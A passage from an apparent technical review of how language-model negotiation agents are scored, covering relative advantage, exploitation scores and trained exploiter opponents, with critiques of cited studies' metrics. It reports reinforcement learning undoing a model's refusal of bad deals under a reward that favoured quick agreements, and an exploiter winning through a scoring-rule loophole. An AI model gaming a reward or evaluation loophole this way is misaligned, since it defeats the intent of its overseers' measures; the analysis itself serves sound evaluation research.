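| 8B buyer | 70 → 86 → 70 | 22 → 41 → 20 | 16 → 35 → 14 |
| 8B seller | 80 → 70 → 78 | 33 → 61 → 32 | 26 → 43 → 25 |
| 14B buyer | 97 → 72 → 96 | 23 → 45 → 22 | 23 → 32 → 21 |
| 14B seller | 97 → 49 → 99 | 39 → 58 → 40 | 38 → 29 → 40 |

Imitation nearly doubled the share per deal in three of the four cases and raised it by about half in the fourth. It also cut the deal rate in three cases, most sharply for the larger seller, which then failed to close half of the available deals. The smaller buyer closed more deals after imitation. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that this model was so weak at first that imitation mainly taught it to negotiate coherently. Reinforcement learning then returned both the share per deal and the deal rate almost exactly to their levels before imitation.

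The overall share shows whether the lost deals were worth it. They were not for the larger seller, whose overall share fell from 38% to 29%. In the other three cases, the imitating model earned more overall than the untrained one. Rejecting more deals cannot explain these gains by itself, because a model that kept its old prices and walked away from some profitable deals would raise its share per deal but lower its overall share. The three models must also have obtained better terms or closed deals that they had previously missed.

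The table also gives reason to doubt the researchers' explanation for the reversal, which is that the reward never scored closing a deal worse than walking away. The monetary part of the reward is the surplus share if there is a deal and zero if there is none, so its average over these scenarios is the overall share in the last column. Reinforcement learning lowered that average in three of four cases, which means the models in those cases scored worse on this part of the reward after training.

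Something else must have outweighed it. The rest of the reward, worth up to 1.5 points compared with 1 for the surplus share, depended on well-formed actions and on not accepting or proposing worse terms than before. Negotiations that exceeded the model's memory limit received zero total reward. Both the additional rewards and the zero score could favour quick agreements, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

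### Deals that are worse than no deal

When no price suits both sides, the product of deal rate and value is not a useful measure, because every deal is a mistake for at least one side. Bergemann and colleagues therefore ran 400 further scenarios of this kind in each test. They count a *violation* whenever a party accepts a price beyond its own limit, but never when it walks away. Their formal definition of the game gives a violation a utility of minus infinity, so a single one would make any average minus infinity, and a separate count is the only practical way to report violations.

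Before training, the smaller seller sold below its minimum in 4% of these scenarios against each opponent. Imitation reduced this to 0.5% against GPT-4.1 and 0.25% against o3-mini, but reinforcement learning then brought the violations back. The larger seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Imitation had thus taught the smaller seller when to refuse, and reinforcement learning undid this. This loss was not visible in the deal rate, which had simply returned to normal.

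Averages over opponents can also hide violations. In the tournament of leading models, GPT-4.1 had an overall violation rate of 2.3% as a seller in scenarios where no deal made sense. The rate was 11.5% against o3 and zero against each of the other four opponents, so a test without o3 would have missed the violations.

### Relative advantage

Mean payoff leaves out what the opponent earned. The timid policy and the hardline policy both average 2.0, but the timid policy's opponents average 5.5 units and the hardline policy's opponents average 0.5. Duan and colleagues introduced a measure in *GTBENCH* that compares the two sides directly. They add up each side's score over all matches and compute

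relative advantage = (own total − opponent's total) / (own total + opponent's total).

They call it *normalized relative advantage*, or NRA. The formula contains only the payoffs that the two sides obtained. The abbreviation might suggest a regret measure, but NRA is not one, because regret compares the payoff obtained with what a better policy would have earned.

If neither total is negative, the relative advantage lies between −1 and +1. It is 0 when both sides earn the same and +1 when the opponent earns nothing. It equals twice the policy's share of the combined payoff, minus 1. For example, a policy that takes 8 of 10 units has a share of 80% and a relative advantage of +0.6.

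For zero-sum games such as noughts and crosses, Duan and colleagues score a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Relative advantage is then the proportion of matches won minus the proportion lost, which is a sensible measure of who plays better. Their language models scored about −1 against a search algorithm in four board games, meaning they lost almost every match. For games that are not zero-sum, including negotiation, the formula uses the payoffs themselves.

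Arumugam and colleagues compute the ratio for each opponent, then average it over the opponents in all pools. Their mean payoff covers only the training pool, so the two columns in their results are based on different sets of opponents. They report no relative advantage for Kuhn poker, where the two players' winnings always add up to zero and computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero.

The same problem occurs in the demand game when every round against an opponent breaks down, because both totals are then zero and 0/0 is undefined.

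| Policy | Soft | Fair | Selfish | Hard | Mean, 0/0 dropped | Mean, 0/0 counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | +0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Even-split | +0.43 | 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Hardline | +0.6 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | +0.6 | +0.15 |

This ranking reverses the one by mean payoff, however we treat the breakdowns. The accommodating policy comes last even though it earns more than twice as much as the hardline policy.

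The hardline policy's score depends on how we treat breakdowns. If we drop the undefined cases, the average covers only the soft opponent and is +0.6. If we count them as zero, it is +0.15. If we count them as −1, treating a total failure to agree as the worst possible result, it is −0.6. Arumugam and colleagues give no rule for this case, although their main negotiation results show breakdown rates of 56% or more.

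Even when the ratio is defined, breakdowns don't lower it, because they add zero to both totals. If the hardline policy reached only one deal with an opponent in 50 matches, taking 8 units to the opponent's 2, its relative advantage would be +0.6, the same as if it had made that deal in all 50.

### What a high relative advantage rewards

A policy can raise its relative advantage by earning more or by making the opponent earn less. In the eight rounds of the iterated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, the steady cooperator and its opponent earned 24 points each, which gives a relative advantage of 0. The steady defector earned 12 points to tit-for-tat's 7, which gives a higher relative advantage of +0.26, even though it earned half as many points as the cooperator.

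In the demand game, a policy trained to maximise relative advantage, with breakdowns counted as zero, should take 8 units from the soft opponent and 5 from the fair one. It should refuse any deal with the selfish and hard opponents, because accepting 3 units to their 7 would count as −0.4. This policy scores +0.15 and earns 3.25 units per round, while the accommodating policy earns 4.5. The hardline policy also scores +0.15, although it earns only 2.0 units per round, because a 5–5 agreement with the fair opponent and a breakdown both count as zero.

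Relative advantage also does not depend on how much the two sides gain together. If both demand 1, they waste 8 of the 10 units, but their relative advantage is 0, just as when both demand 5. Duan and colleagues found that their models' relative advantage over conventional programs was usually close to 0 in games of chance and hidden information, including negotiation, and concluded that the models and programs were equally competitive. In a negotiation, two skilled bargainers or two poor ones could produce that result. To see what the agreements were worth, they had to plot the value each side received. The plot showed that some models accepted very unequal divisions, while GPT-4 had trouble reaching agreement at all.

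Payoff and relative advantage moved in opposite directions in the SEPO study's auctions. After both stages of training, Gemma's mean payoff rose from 0.51 to 0.75 per round, while its relative advantage fell from +0.48 to +0.13. Qwen's payoff also rose and its relative advantage fell. Because the two measures cover different opponents, we can't tell how much of the divergence comes from opponents also earning more.

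Subtracting outside options first is right for payoff but creates another problem for this measure. If the accommodating policy's client has an outside option of 3, the deal with the hard opponent gives the client a surplus of −1 and the opponent a surplus of 8. The formula then gives −9/7, or about −1.3, which is outside the measure's intended range.

Relative advantage does separate the timid policy (−0.40) from the hardline one, which mean payoff cannot do. But the two sides' mean payoffs, listed next to the deal rate, do this too and keep the information that the ratio discards:

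| Policy | Deal rate | Own mean payoff | Opponents' mean payoff | Combined, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 100% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Even-split | 50% | 2.5 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Hardline | 25% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Timid | 100% | 2.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The opponents of the accommodating and timid policies earn the same 5.5 units. But the accommodating policy takes everything its opponents leave, while the timid policy lets a quarter of the available units go to nobody.

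## Scoring exploitation by a pool of aggressive opponents

The *exploitation score* is the average gain of the opponents in the exploit pool, and lower is better. It leaves out the soft and fair opponents, who don't try to take advantage of anyone. The accommodating policy's opponents average 5.5 units when those two groups are included. Exploitability is a different measure. It is what the most damaging possible opponent could gain, and finding it requires a search.

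We need a baseline payoff to measure how much an opponent gained. Two baselines are in use, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

### Two definitions under one name

In their method section, Arumugam and colleagues give a formula that subtracts a fair reference payoff from what the opponent earned. The reference is the payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the payoff for a fair split in negotiation. In their list of metrics, they subtract the policy's own payoff instead. We can call the first result the *excess* and the second the *gap*:

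excess = opponent's payoff − fair payoff

gap = opponent's payoff − policy's own payoff

The excess and the gap are both payoffs per round, averaged over the opponents in the pool. The excess is how much more an opponent earned by being aggressive than it would have earned by dealing fairly, while the gap is how much more it earned than the agent. The study treats them as the same quantity and introduces the excess as the opponents' advantage over the agent, which is actually the gap.

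The gap and the excess differ widely in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a policy plays eight rounds against an opponent that always defects, and cooperates in *k* of them. In each of those *k* rounds, the policy earns 0 and the opponent earns 5. Both earn 1 in each of the other rounds. The gap is then 5*k*/8 and the excess is *k*/2 − 2.

| Rounds in which the policy cooperates | Excess | Gap | Models with a reported score equal to the gap |
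|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0 | |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.625 | Gemma at all three stages |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.25 | Qwen after both stages of training |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | |
| 5 | +0.5 | 3.125 | Qwen after imitation |
| 8 | +2.0 | 5.0 | Qwen before training |

An opponent can earn at most 5 in a round, so the excess is at most 5 − 3 = 2. The study reports 5.000 for untrained Qwen, so this figure must be the gap. The gap can average 5 only if the opponent defected and Qwen cooperated in every round of every episode. Intermediate scores are less informative, because 3.125 could come from five rounds of cooperation in each episode or from a mixture of longer and shorter runs.

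The row for four rounds shows why the two definitions need different names. The defector earns 3 per round, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, so the excess is zero even though the policy earns only 0.5.

The figure of 5.000 also conflicts with the study's list of opponents. The exploit pool for this game has a second opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Against a policy that always cooperates, this opponent averages 4 per round and the policy averages 1.5, a gap of 2.5. The average gap over both opponents would be 3.75. A score of 5.000 fits a test against the constant defector alone.

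### The cost of cooperating first

Against the constant defector, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and defects in the other seven. It falls 5 points behind in the first round and no further, so its gap is 5/8 = 0.625. Any other policy that cooperates first does at least as badly, because a constant defector never scores less than its opponent in any round and the 5 points cannot be won back.

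A policy must defect from the first move to score zero against this opponent, but doing so can lower its payoff against others. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then, like ordinary tit-for-tat, copies the other player's last move. When the two meet, they take turns defecting, and each earns 20 points over eight rounds, compared with 24 if both had cooperated throughout.

In their text and in a summary of all the games, Arumugam and colleagues give Gemma's score as 0.625 before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. They conclude that Gemma did not converge towards tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score exactly 0.625. If Gemma was already playing a similar strategy, training could have lowered its score only by teaching it to defect against a stranger.

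The main table for the game gives different figures for Gemma: 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703. These cannot come from 20 episodes against one opponent. Each round adds 5, 0 or −5 to the difference between the players, so the average over 160 rounds must be a multiple of 0.03125, and neither 0.703 nor 0.828 is. Both fit 40 episodes, which would be 20 against each of two opponents. The main table may therefore include the alternating defector while the summary leaves it out.

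The floor depends on the pool. If the alternating defector opens with defection, it and tit-for-tat exploit each other equally often, and the gap between them is zero. Tit-for-tat's average over both opponents is then 0.3125. In a separate comparison of two training methods, the study reports scores of 0.33 and 0.312 for this game and treats the second as an improvement. Both are close to what tit-for-tat would score, so there was little room for improvement. The floor also depends on the number of rounds. Over 60 rounds against the constant defector, tit-for-tat's gap would be 0.083 instead of 0.625, although it plays the same way.

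In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no opponent can build a total lead over tit-for-tat larger than the biggest payoff difference possible in one round. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) proves this for any symmetric game with two moves per player. An opponent gets ahead by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates. Before it can do so again, it must get tit-for-tat to return to cooperation, which requires cooperating while tit-for-tat defects and losing the whole lead.

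With more than two moves, the guarantee can fail, and it does fail in the demand game. Suppose an opponent of the copycat demands 9, 2 and 1 in rotation. Once the cycle is under way, the rounds go as follows:

| Opponent demands | Copycat demands | Opponent earns | Copycat earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The opponent earns 7 more units than the copycat every three rounds, for as long as they play, so the gap is +2.33 units per round. But it earns only 3.33 units per round, when it could have earned 5 by demanding 5 every time, so the excess is −1.67. This cycle is therefore a way to beat the copycat, but not to maximize the opponent's own payoff.

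### Refusing every deal gets a perfect score

In v1, the study's version of the demand game, the exploit pool consists of the selfish and hard opponents. The next table adds a policy that always demands 3. As before, the policy's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Policy | Selfish (7) | Hard (8) | Own mean payoff | Excess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 3 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 2.5 | +2.5 | 5.0 |
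| Timid (demands 2) | 2 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 2.0 | +2.5 | 5.5 |
| Always demands 3 | 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| Even-split | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Hardline | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0 |

The accommodating policy makes the best reply to both opponents and earns the most, but it has by far the worst score of our three original policies. Even-split and hardline earn nothing and get a perfect gap of zero. In this pool, a policy can reach zero only if every round breaks down, because any deal with the selfish opponent leaves it at least 4 units behind and any deal with the hard opponent leaves it at least 6 behind.

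Using the excess would not remove the conflict, because refusal gets the best value on that measure too. The excess also does not distinguish the timid policy from the accommodating one because, unlike the gap, it leaves out the unit that the timid policy fails to claim from the selfish opponent.

Averaging the excess over opponents can also hide exploitation. The policy that always demands 3 has an average of −1.5, even though the selfish opponent takes 7 units from it in every round, because the breakdown with the hard opponent counts as −5. Arumugam and colleagues write that no opponent in the pool can profitably exploit a policy whose score is zero. This doesn't follow if a negative value for one opponent can cancel a positive value for another. They may count negative values as zero, because they report scores of exactly 0.000 four times in Kuhn poker, where the cards vary from hand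 to hand and such scores would otherwise be very unlikely.

The weights in the study's objective penalise yielding to aggressive opponents far more than they reward it. If a policy yields to the hard opponent in every round, it gains 2 units per round from one of the four training opponents, so its mean payoff rises by 0.5. The average gap over the two members of the exploit pool rises by 3, which the objective multiplies by a weight of 3, for a penalty of 9. A separate penalty for breakdowns favours yielding, but it is at most 1.8. Yielding to the selfish opponent is even less worthwhile, because that opponent is not in the training pool and a deal with it adds nothing to the measured payoff.

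One way to avoid rewarding refusal is to score the policy's own payoff against aggressive opponents. Liu and colleagues scored their trained buyer this way against hostile sellers. Against the seller that used insults and threats, it scored 0.50, more than three times as much as the best general-purpose model. A buyer that walked away from every hostile seller would have scored zero, the same as one that paid its whole budget. To tell whether the insults helped the seller, we also need the seller's payoff.

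A pool also has to contain opponents that can profit. The only aggressive opponent in the study's auction always bids 3 for an item that is worth 2 or 4 to it with equal probability, so it gains or loses 1 whenever it wins and averages zero. A policy can expect to fall behind this bidder only if it bids 3 for items that it values at 2. The reported scores in the auction run from 0 to 0.25. Over 120 rounds, random variation in the item values alone typically moves the average by about 0.09, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

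### What the published v1 scores imply

For v1, Arumugam and colleagues report these exploitation scores:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The individual moves are unpublished, so any account of how the models behaved has to be inferred from these averages. But the figures are clearly not the excess, which cannot exceed 2.5 in this pool.

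Gemma's score of 3.00 after imitation matches full accommodation if the scores use the scale that the study describes for training. On that scale, an even split of 5 units is worth 3.0, so each unit counts as 0.6. Full accommodation has a gap of 5 units, which converts to 3.00. This also fits the researchers' view that imitation taught Gemma to concede too much.

There are reasons to doubt it, though. Gemma could not know in the first round whether it faced a demand of 7 or 8, so it would have had to guess right both times. The study also reports a 34% breakdown rate for this version of Gemma. Full accommodation would produce no breakdowns against these two opponents, although the rate may cover others too. The exploitation scores may also be in raw units, as the payoffs appear to be. In that case 3.00 is three fifths of the full 5, the score Gemma would get if it yielded in 60% of its rounds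 against each opponent. A policy that always demands 3 would score 2.00 in raw units, which is the score reported for Gemma after both stages and for Qwen after imitation.

Untrained Gemma's score of zero is harder to reconcile with the study's explanation that Gemma was already demanding 10 minus the opponent's last demand. If Gemma opens with a demand of 5, the first round breaks down against both opponents. Under this rule, in each of the remaining three rounds it demands 3 against the selfish opponent, which gets 4 units more than Gemma, and 2 against the hard opponent, which gets 6 more. Averaged over the four rounds, the gap is 3 × 4/4 = 3 for the selfish opponent and 3 × 6/4 = 4.5 for the hard one. The mean of the two is 3.75, or 2.25 on the training scale. The excess is not zero either, at about +0.6 in raw units.

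So a model that follows the rule cannot score zero under either definition. The gap is zero only if Gemma never made a deal with either opponent, for example because it kept demanding 5. The explanation and the score can't both be right. If the score is right, untrained Gemma was holding out, and imitation moved it towards the best reply to these two opponents, whereas the study says imitation degraded the policy.

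The same reasoning applies to Qwen, whose score of zero after both stages is one of the study's main results. That score implies that Qwen refused every deal with the selfish and hard opponents. Over the same training, its mean payoff against the training pool doubled from 1.08 to 2.17. These results are compatible because a policy that always demands 4 earns 4 units from opponents that demand 5 or 6 and nothing from one that demands 8. Qwen seems to have learned to deal with moderate opponents and refuse extreme ones. Many clients would want that from a negotiator, but it is not the best reply to every opponent in the pool.

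### Why refusal can be worth its cost

A fixed opponent that demands 8 will keep demanding 8 even when refused, so a policy that refuses it loses 2 units per round and gains nothing later. Outside a test, opponents may learn how a policy behaves and choose their demands accordingly. In the demand game, the best response to the accommodating policy is to demand 9, which leaves the policy 1 unit. The best response to even-split is to demand 5, which leaves it 5, and the best response to hardline is to demand 2, which leaves it 8. Ranking the three policies by their payoffs against opponents that adapt therefore reverses their ranking by mean payoff against the four fixed opponents.

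Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested simple learning algorithms that look for the best reply to their opponent's play against a program named Bully. One of their games was chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. If neither swerves, each gets 1. Bully always went straight, and the learners found that their best reply was to swerve. Bully averaged about 3.37 points per round, more than the 3 it would have earned if both had swerved.

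Littman and Stone's other program, Godfather, offers to cooperate and punishes any opponent that does not. In the prisoner's dilemma it amounts to tit-for-tat. The threat works only on an opponent that can learn from it. A learner that could remember its own previous move came to cooperate with Godfather almost all the time, and the average payoff was 2.95 out of 3. A learner without that memory mostly failed to cooperate, because it could not connect the punishment with what it had done.

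Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that the agreements their language models reached depended heavily on the opening offers, and much less on how much each side valued the different terms. An aggressive opponent that opens with an extreme demand could therefore expect a better deal.

People refuse bad offers even when refusing costs them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. According to *Ultimatum game*, an Alignment Forum article, people almost always accept $5 and are more likely to refuse as the offer gets lower. About 85% of proposers offer at least $4. People are much more willing to accept $2 when the rules prevent the proposer from offering more, so they seem to object to the proposer's choice and not just to the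 small amount. A fixed opponent in a test resembles the restricted proposer because refusing cannot make either one offer more.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) measured how much each side loses when a player refuses to give in to extortion. In the experiment, 60 students each played 60 rounds against a program without being told what the opponent was. Half the programs were *extortionate*. They cooperated often enough that the student would earn most by always cooperating, but less often than the student did, so the programs always came out ahead. The other programs were generous and let the student come out ahead.

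The extortionate programs outscored the students but earned €0.19 to €0.21 per round, compared with about €0.24 for the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and 68% with generous programs. When students cooperated 10 percentage points less with the stronger extortioner, the extortioner lost about €0.029 per round and the students lost €0.011. Judged by the gap, the extortioners exploited these students. But they earned less than the generous programs, and by that kind of comparison, which the excess also makes, the students' resistance worked.

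*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, however, reports that extortion earned more than generosity when people knew they were playing a computer and the game was long enough. After some learning, these players cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. One plausible reason is that there is little point in punishing a program that cannot learn from it.

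In theory, too, the outcome depends on which side is fixed. If an extortioner never changes its strategy, the other player's best reply is full cooperation. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, studied the opposite case, in which the other player holds to a fixed strategy, and identified strategies they call *unbending*. Against these, an extortioner loses more the larger the share it tries to take, and it earns the most by offering an equal split.

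Whether a client's policy should hold out against hard bargainers depends on how many of them would lower their demands in response. Suppose they all demand 8 out of 10 from a policy that yields, which then earns 2. If the policy is known to hold out for 5, some will ask for 5 and the rest will still demand 8, leaving the policy with nothing. Holding out earns more on average if more than 40% of them lower their demand, because 40% of 5 is 2. A test against fixed opponents cannot estimate that percentage, so anyone who gives the exploitation score a high weight is assuming it is large.

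### Discouraging hard demands at a lower cost

A policy can make hard demands unprofitable while still accepting some unfair deals. *Ultimatum game* describes a rule suggested by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The responder always accepts a fair offer and accepts an unfair one just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the proposer keeps $6 of $10 and offers $4, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 an even split would give, and the responder expects about $3.32. The unfair offer could be an honest mistake, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives as a reason not to punish the proposer more severely.

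In the demand game, a policy that recognises its opponent could yield to the selfish one with a probability just under 5/7 and to the hard one with a probability just under 5/8. Each opponent then earns just under 5 units on average:

| Policy | Own mean payoff | Excess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 2.5 | +2.5 | 5.0 |
| Yields at random | 1.7 | about 0 | 3.3 |
| Never yields | 0 | −5.0 | 0 |

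Yielding at random loses 0.8 units per round compared with always yielding, while refusing every time loses 2.5. The excess correctly shows that hard demands are no longer profitable. The gap is still 3.3, so a developer who looked only at it would keep training the policy to refuse more deals, although further refusals would lose the client money and only widen the deterrent's margin.

In repeated games, a policy can get the same effect by tracking its partner's unfair gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that compares each of its partner's moves with the cooperative one and adds up how much the partner gained by departing from it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent stops cooperating for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again. A constant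 defector still occasionally gains at this agent's expense, so the agent's gap is above zero, but a partner gets its highest payoff by cooperating.

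## Training an opponent to find the worst case

A policy that always demands 4 gets a perfect exploitation score in the SEPO study's version of the demand game, because neither opponent in the exploit pool ever reaches a deal with it. An opponent that demands 6 would get 6 units to the policy's 4 in every round, but the pool has no such opponent. To find out how much others can exploit a policy, we have to search for the opponent that does best against it.

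In the demand game this search is easy because four rounds allow only 9⁴ = 6,561 possible sequences of demands. If the policy always reacts to the same history in the same way, one of those sequences is a best reply to it. A negotiation in ordinary sentences has far too many possible moves to try them all, so researchers instead train an opponent, called an *exploiter*.

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

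In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's *exploitability* is how much more than the value of the game an opponent wins by playing the best reply to it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains an average of 0.25 points per round. No other reply does better, and the value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player that chooses all three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

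In many games the two seats differ, for example because one player moves first, so a full test covers both. *NashConv* adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other player's policy stays the same:

NashConv = (player 1's best-reply payoff − its current payoff) + (player 2's best-reply payoff − its current payoff).

NashConv is zero only in a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel out, so NashConv is the sum of what the two best-replying opponents win. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that we can therefore compute it without knowing the value of the game. If the rock-heavy policy plays in both seats, NashConv is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

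Published exploitability figures can differ by a factor of two because papers define the term differently. Timbers and colleagues and *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the undivided sum exploitability.

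Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program with one losing line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best reply beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how much training an exploiter needs to succeed.

### What changes in bargaining

The definition does not carry over to bargaining. The demand game has no single value to measure from, since equilibrium payoffs range from 1 to 9. In a zero-sum game, the opponent that earns the most against a policy also harms it the most, but this is not necessarily true in bargaining. For example, an opponent that demands 9 reduces even-split's payoff to zero but also earns nothing itself.

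We can still compute NashConv for a pair of policies, but it no longer measures whether one side takes advantage of the other. If one player demands 8 and the other demands 2, neither can gain by changing its demand, so NashConv is zero. If both demand 2, each could gain 6 units by demanding 8, so NashConv is 12 even though the players earn the same amount.

Two other quantities are more useful: the highest payoff that any opponent can get from the policy, and the policy's own payoff against that opponent. The next table gives both, along with the policy's lowest payoff against any opponent. The policy that yields at random accepts any demand up to 5 and accepts a larger demand *d* with a probability just under 5/*d*.

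| Policy | Lowest payoff against any opponent | Opponent's most profitable demand | Opponent's payoff | Policy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Timid (demands 2) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even-split | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Yields at random | about 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hardline | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

As the last two columns show, opponents can profit most from the accommodating policy, even though its lowest payoff makes it look the most robust of the five. The excess of the most successful opponent, rather than the average over a pool, is +4 for the accommodating policy, 0 for even-split and −3 for hardline.

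Hardline looks best in those columns because they are based on an opponent that works out it should demand 2. Against the four fixed opponents, which never adapt, hardline averaged only 2.0 units. The exploiter test therefore supplements the payoff against fixed opponents but cannot replace it.

Sometimes an opponent has several best replies, and they leave the policy with different payoffs. Against the copycat, for example, an opponent can earn at most 20 units over four rounds. It can do this by demanding 5 every round, which leaves the copycat with 20, or by demanding 1, 9, 1 and 9, which leaves the copycat with 16. A cautious evaluator reports the lower of the copycat's two payoffs, 16.

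### How to train an exploiter

Once the evaluator freezes the policy, the exploiter faces a fixed environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning applies. In bargaining, the exploiter's reward should be its own payoff, because an exploiter rewarded for lowering the policy's payoff could succeed by refusing every deal. The evaluator trains separate exploiters as buyer and as seller, because a policy may be robust in one role and weak in the other.

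*NashDreamer* (2026) gives a detailed protocol for two zero-sum games that are too large for an exact calculation, a version of Battleship and a card game called Goofspiel. For each frozen policy, the researchers trained ten exploiters per seat for 3,000 updates and had each one play 100,000 games. They then added together the highest average from each seat. In Goofspiel, policies trained with a learned model of the game won about as often as they lost against policies trained without one. Exploiters gained 0.17 from the policies trained with the model and 0.36 from policies trained by the same learning rule without it, a difference that direct matches had not revealed.

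Taking the highest of several averages can overstate the result when each average comes from few games. In their rock-paper-scissors study, Lanctot and colleagues measured a loss of 9.3 points per 1,000 rounds for a player that picks each move with equal probability, although nobody can exploit such a player. They attribute this partly to taking the maximum of noisy estimates. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the best exploiter in one set of games and measuring its payoff in a new set.

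### Why the result is only a lower bound

If an exploiter earns 7 units from a policy, the maximum an opponent can earn is at least 7. It could be higher, because training may have stopped short of the best reply.

Timbers and colleagues measured how far learned exploiters fall short of the worst case in games where they knew the exact answer. In two small games of bluffing, their neural-network exploiters found between 86% and 97% of the exact value. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, the learned exploiter found 69% of what an opponent could win from a player that always calls, while a shallow search with a built-in poker rule found 99%. Against a player that moves at random, the learned exploiter found 99% and the shallow search 65%. It is therefore worth running more than one kind of exploiter and reporting the highest result.

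Training an exploiter can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of the chess program AlphaZero, then trained exploiters against versions saved at several stages. An exploiter learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none beat versions saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers suspect that the unsuccessful exploiters never won a game and so had no reward to learn from. When an exploiter gains nothing, the policy may be robust or the search may have failed.

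Their exploiter beat a much stronger Go program by steering it into positions where it ended the game too early. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the program, but the software's scoring rules left the stones on the board, so the program lost. A similar loophole in a negotiation test might be a badly worded offer that the scoring program misreads. Someone therefore has to read the exploiter's games before treating its payoff as evidence that the tested policy bargains badly.

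The same difficulties arise in bargaining. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways to find a best reply in a game where two players with private values divide five to seven items. Even after 20,000 episodes against an opponent trained by playing itself, a standard reinforcement learning method still earned a lower payoff than methods that also searched ahead.

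In the training experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage in effect trained the smaller buyer to exploit GPT-4.1, but the buyer's overall share fell from 35% to 14%. Judging GPT-4.1 by the final buyer would have understated what an opponent can take from it by more than half. The lower bound to report is the highest payoff that any opponent has achieved, including scripts and earlier versions of the exploiter.

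The figures in *NashDreamer* are comparable only between policies whose exploiters had the same training budget. If one developer trains exploiters for an hour and another for a week, the second developer's policy may look worse only because the search was more thorough.

### What fixed opponents miss

The best evidence on how far a fixed pool falls short still comes from the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each program, using two learning algorithms that could each see the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 rounds, and kept the best result. The most damaging opponent in the pool achieved on average 75.2% of that result, and between 50% and 100% for most programs. The pool's true shortfall is presumably larger, because a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how much a program can be exploited. They still used the pool for most of their comparisons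 because it needed far less computation.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested an agent named Solly against both kinds of opponent in a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits, and the players make rising bids on how often a digit occurs in all the hands together. The last bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct, and otherwise pays one unit to each. These are Solly's results in the two-player game:

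| Opponent | Hands played | Solly's average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | +0.19 |
| o3 | 1,000 | +0.09 |
| Expert human players | 100 | −0.04 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −0.12 |

The loss to the human experts has a standard error of 0.10 and could easily be due to chance. The loss to the exploiter is four times its standard error and is the only clear weakness in the table.

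In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues trained an exploiter in each seat against two frozen copies of Solly. The exploiters gained about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against a very early version, but only about 0.25 against later versions, so Solly became harder to exploit with training. A larger exploiter network did no better, which makes it less likely that the exploiters missed a serious weakness because their network was too small. But in games with three or more players, even an exact equilibrium does not guarantee a player a minimum payoff, and two cooperating opponents might have taken more from Solly.

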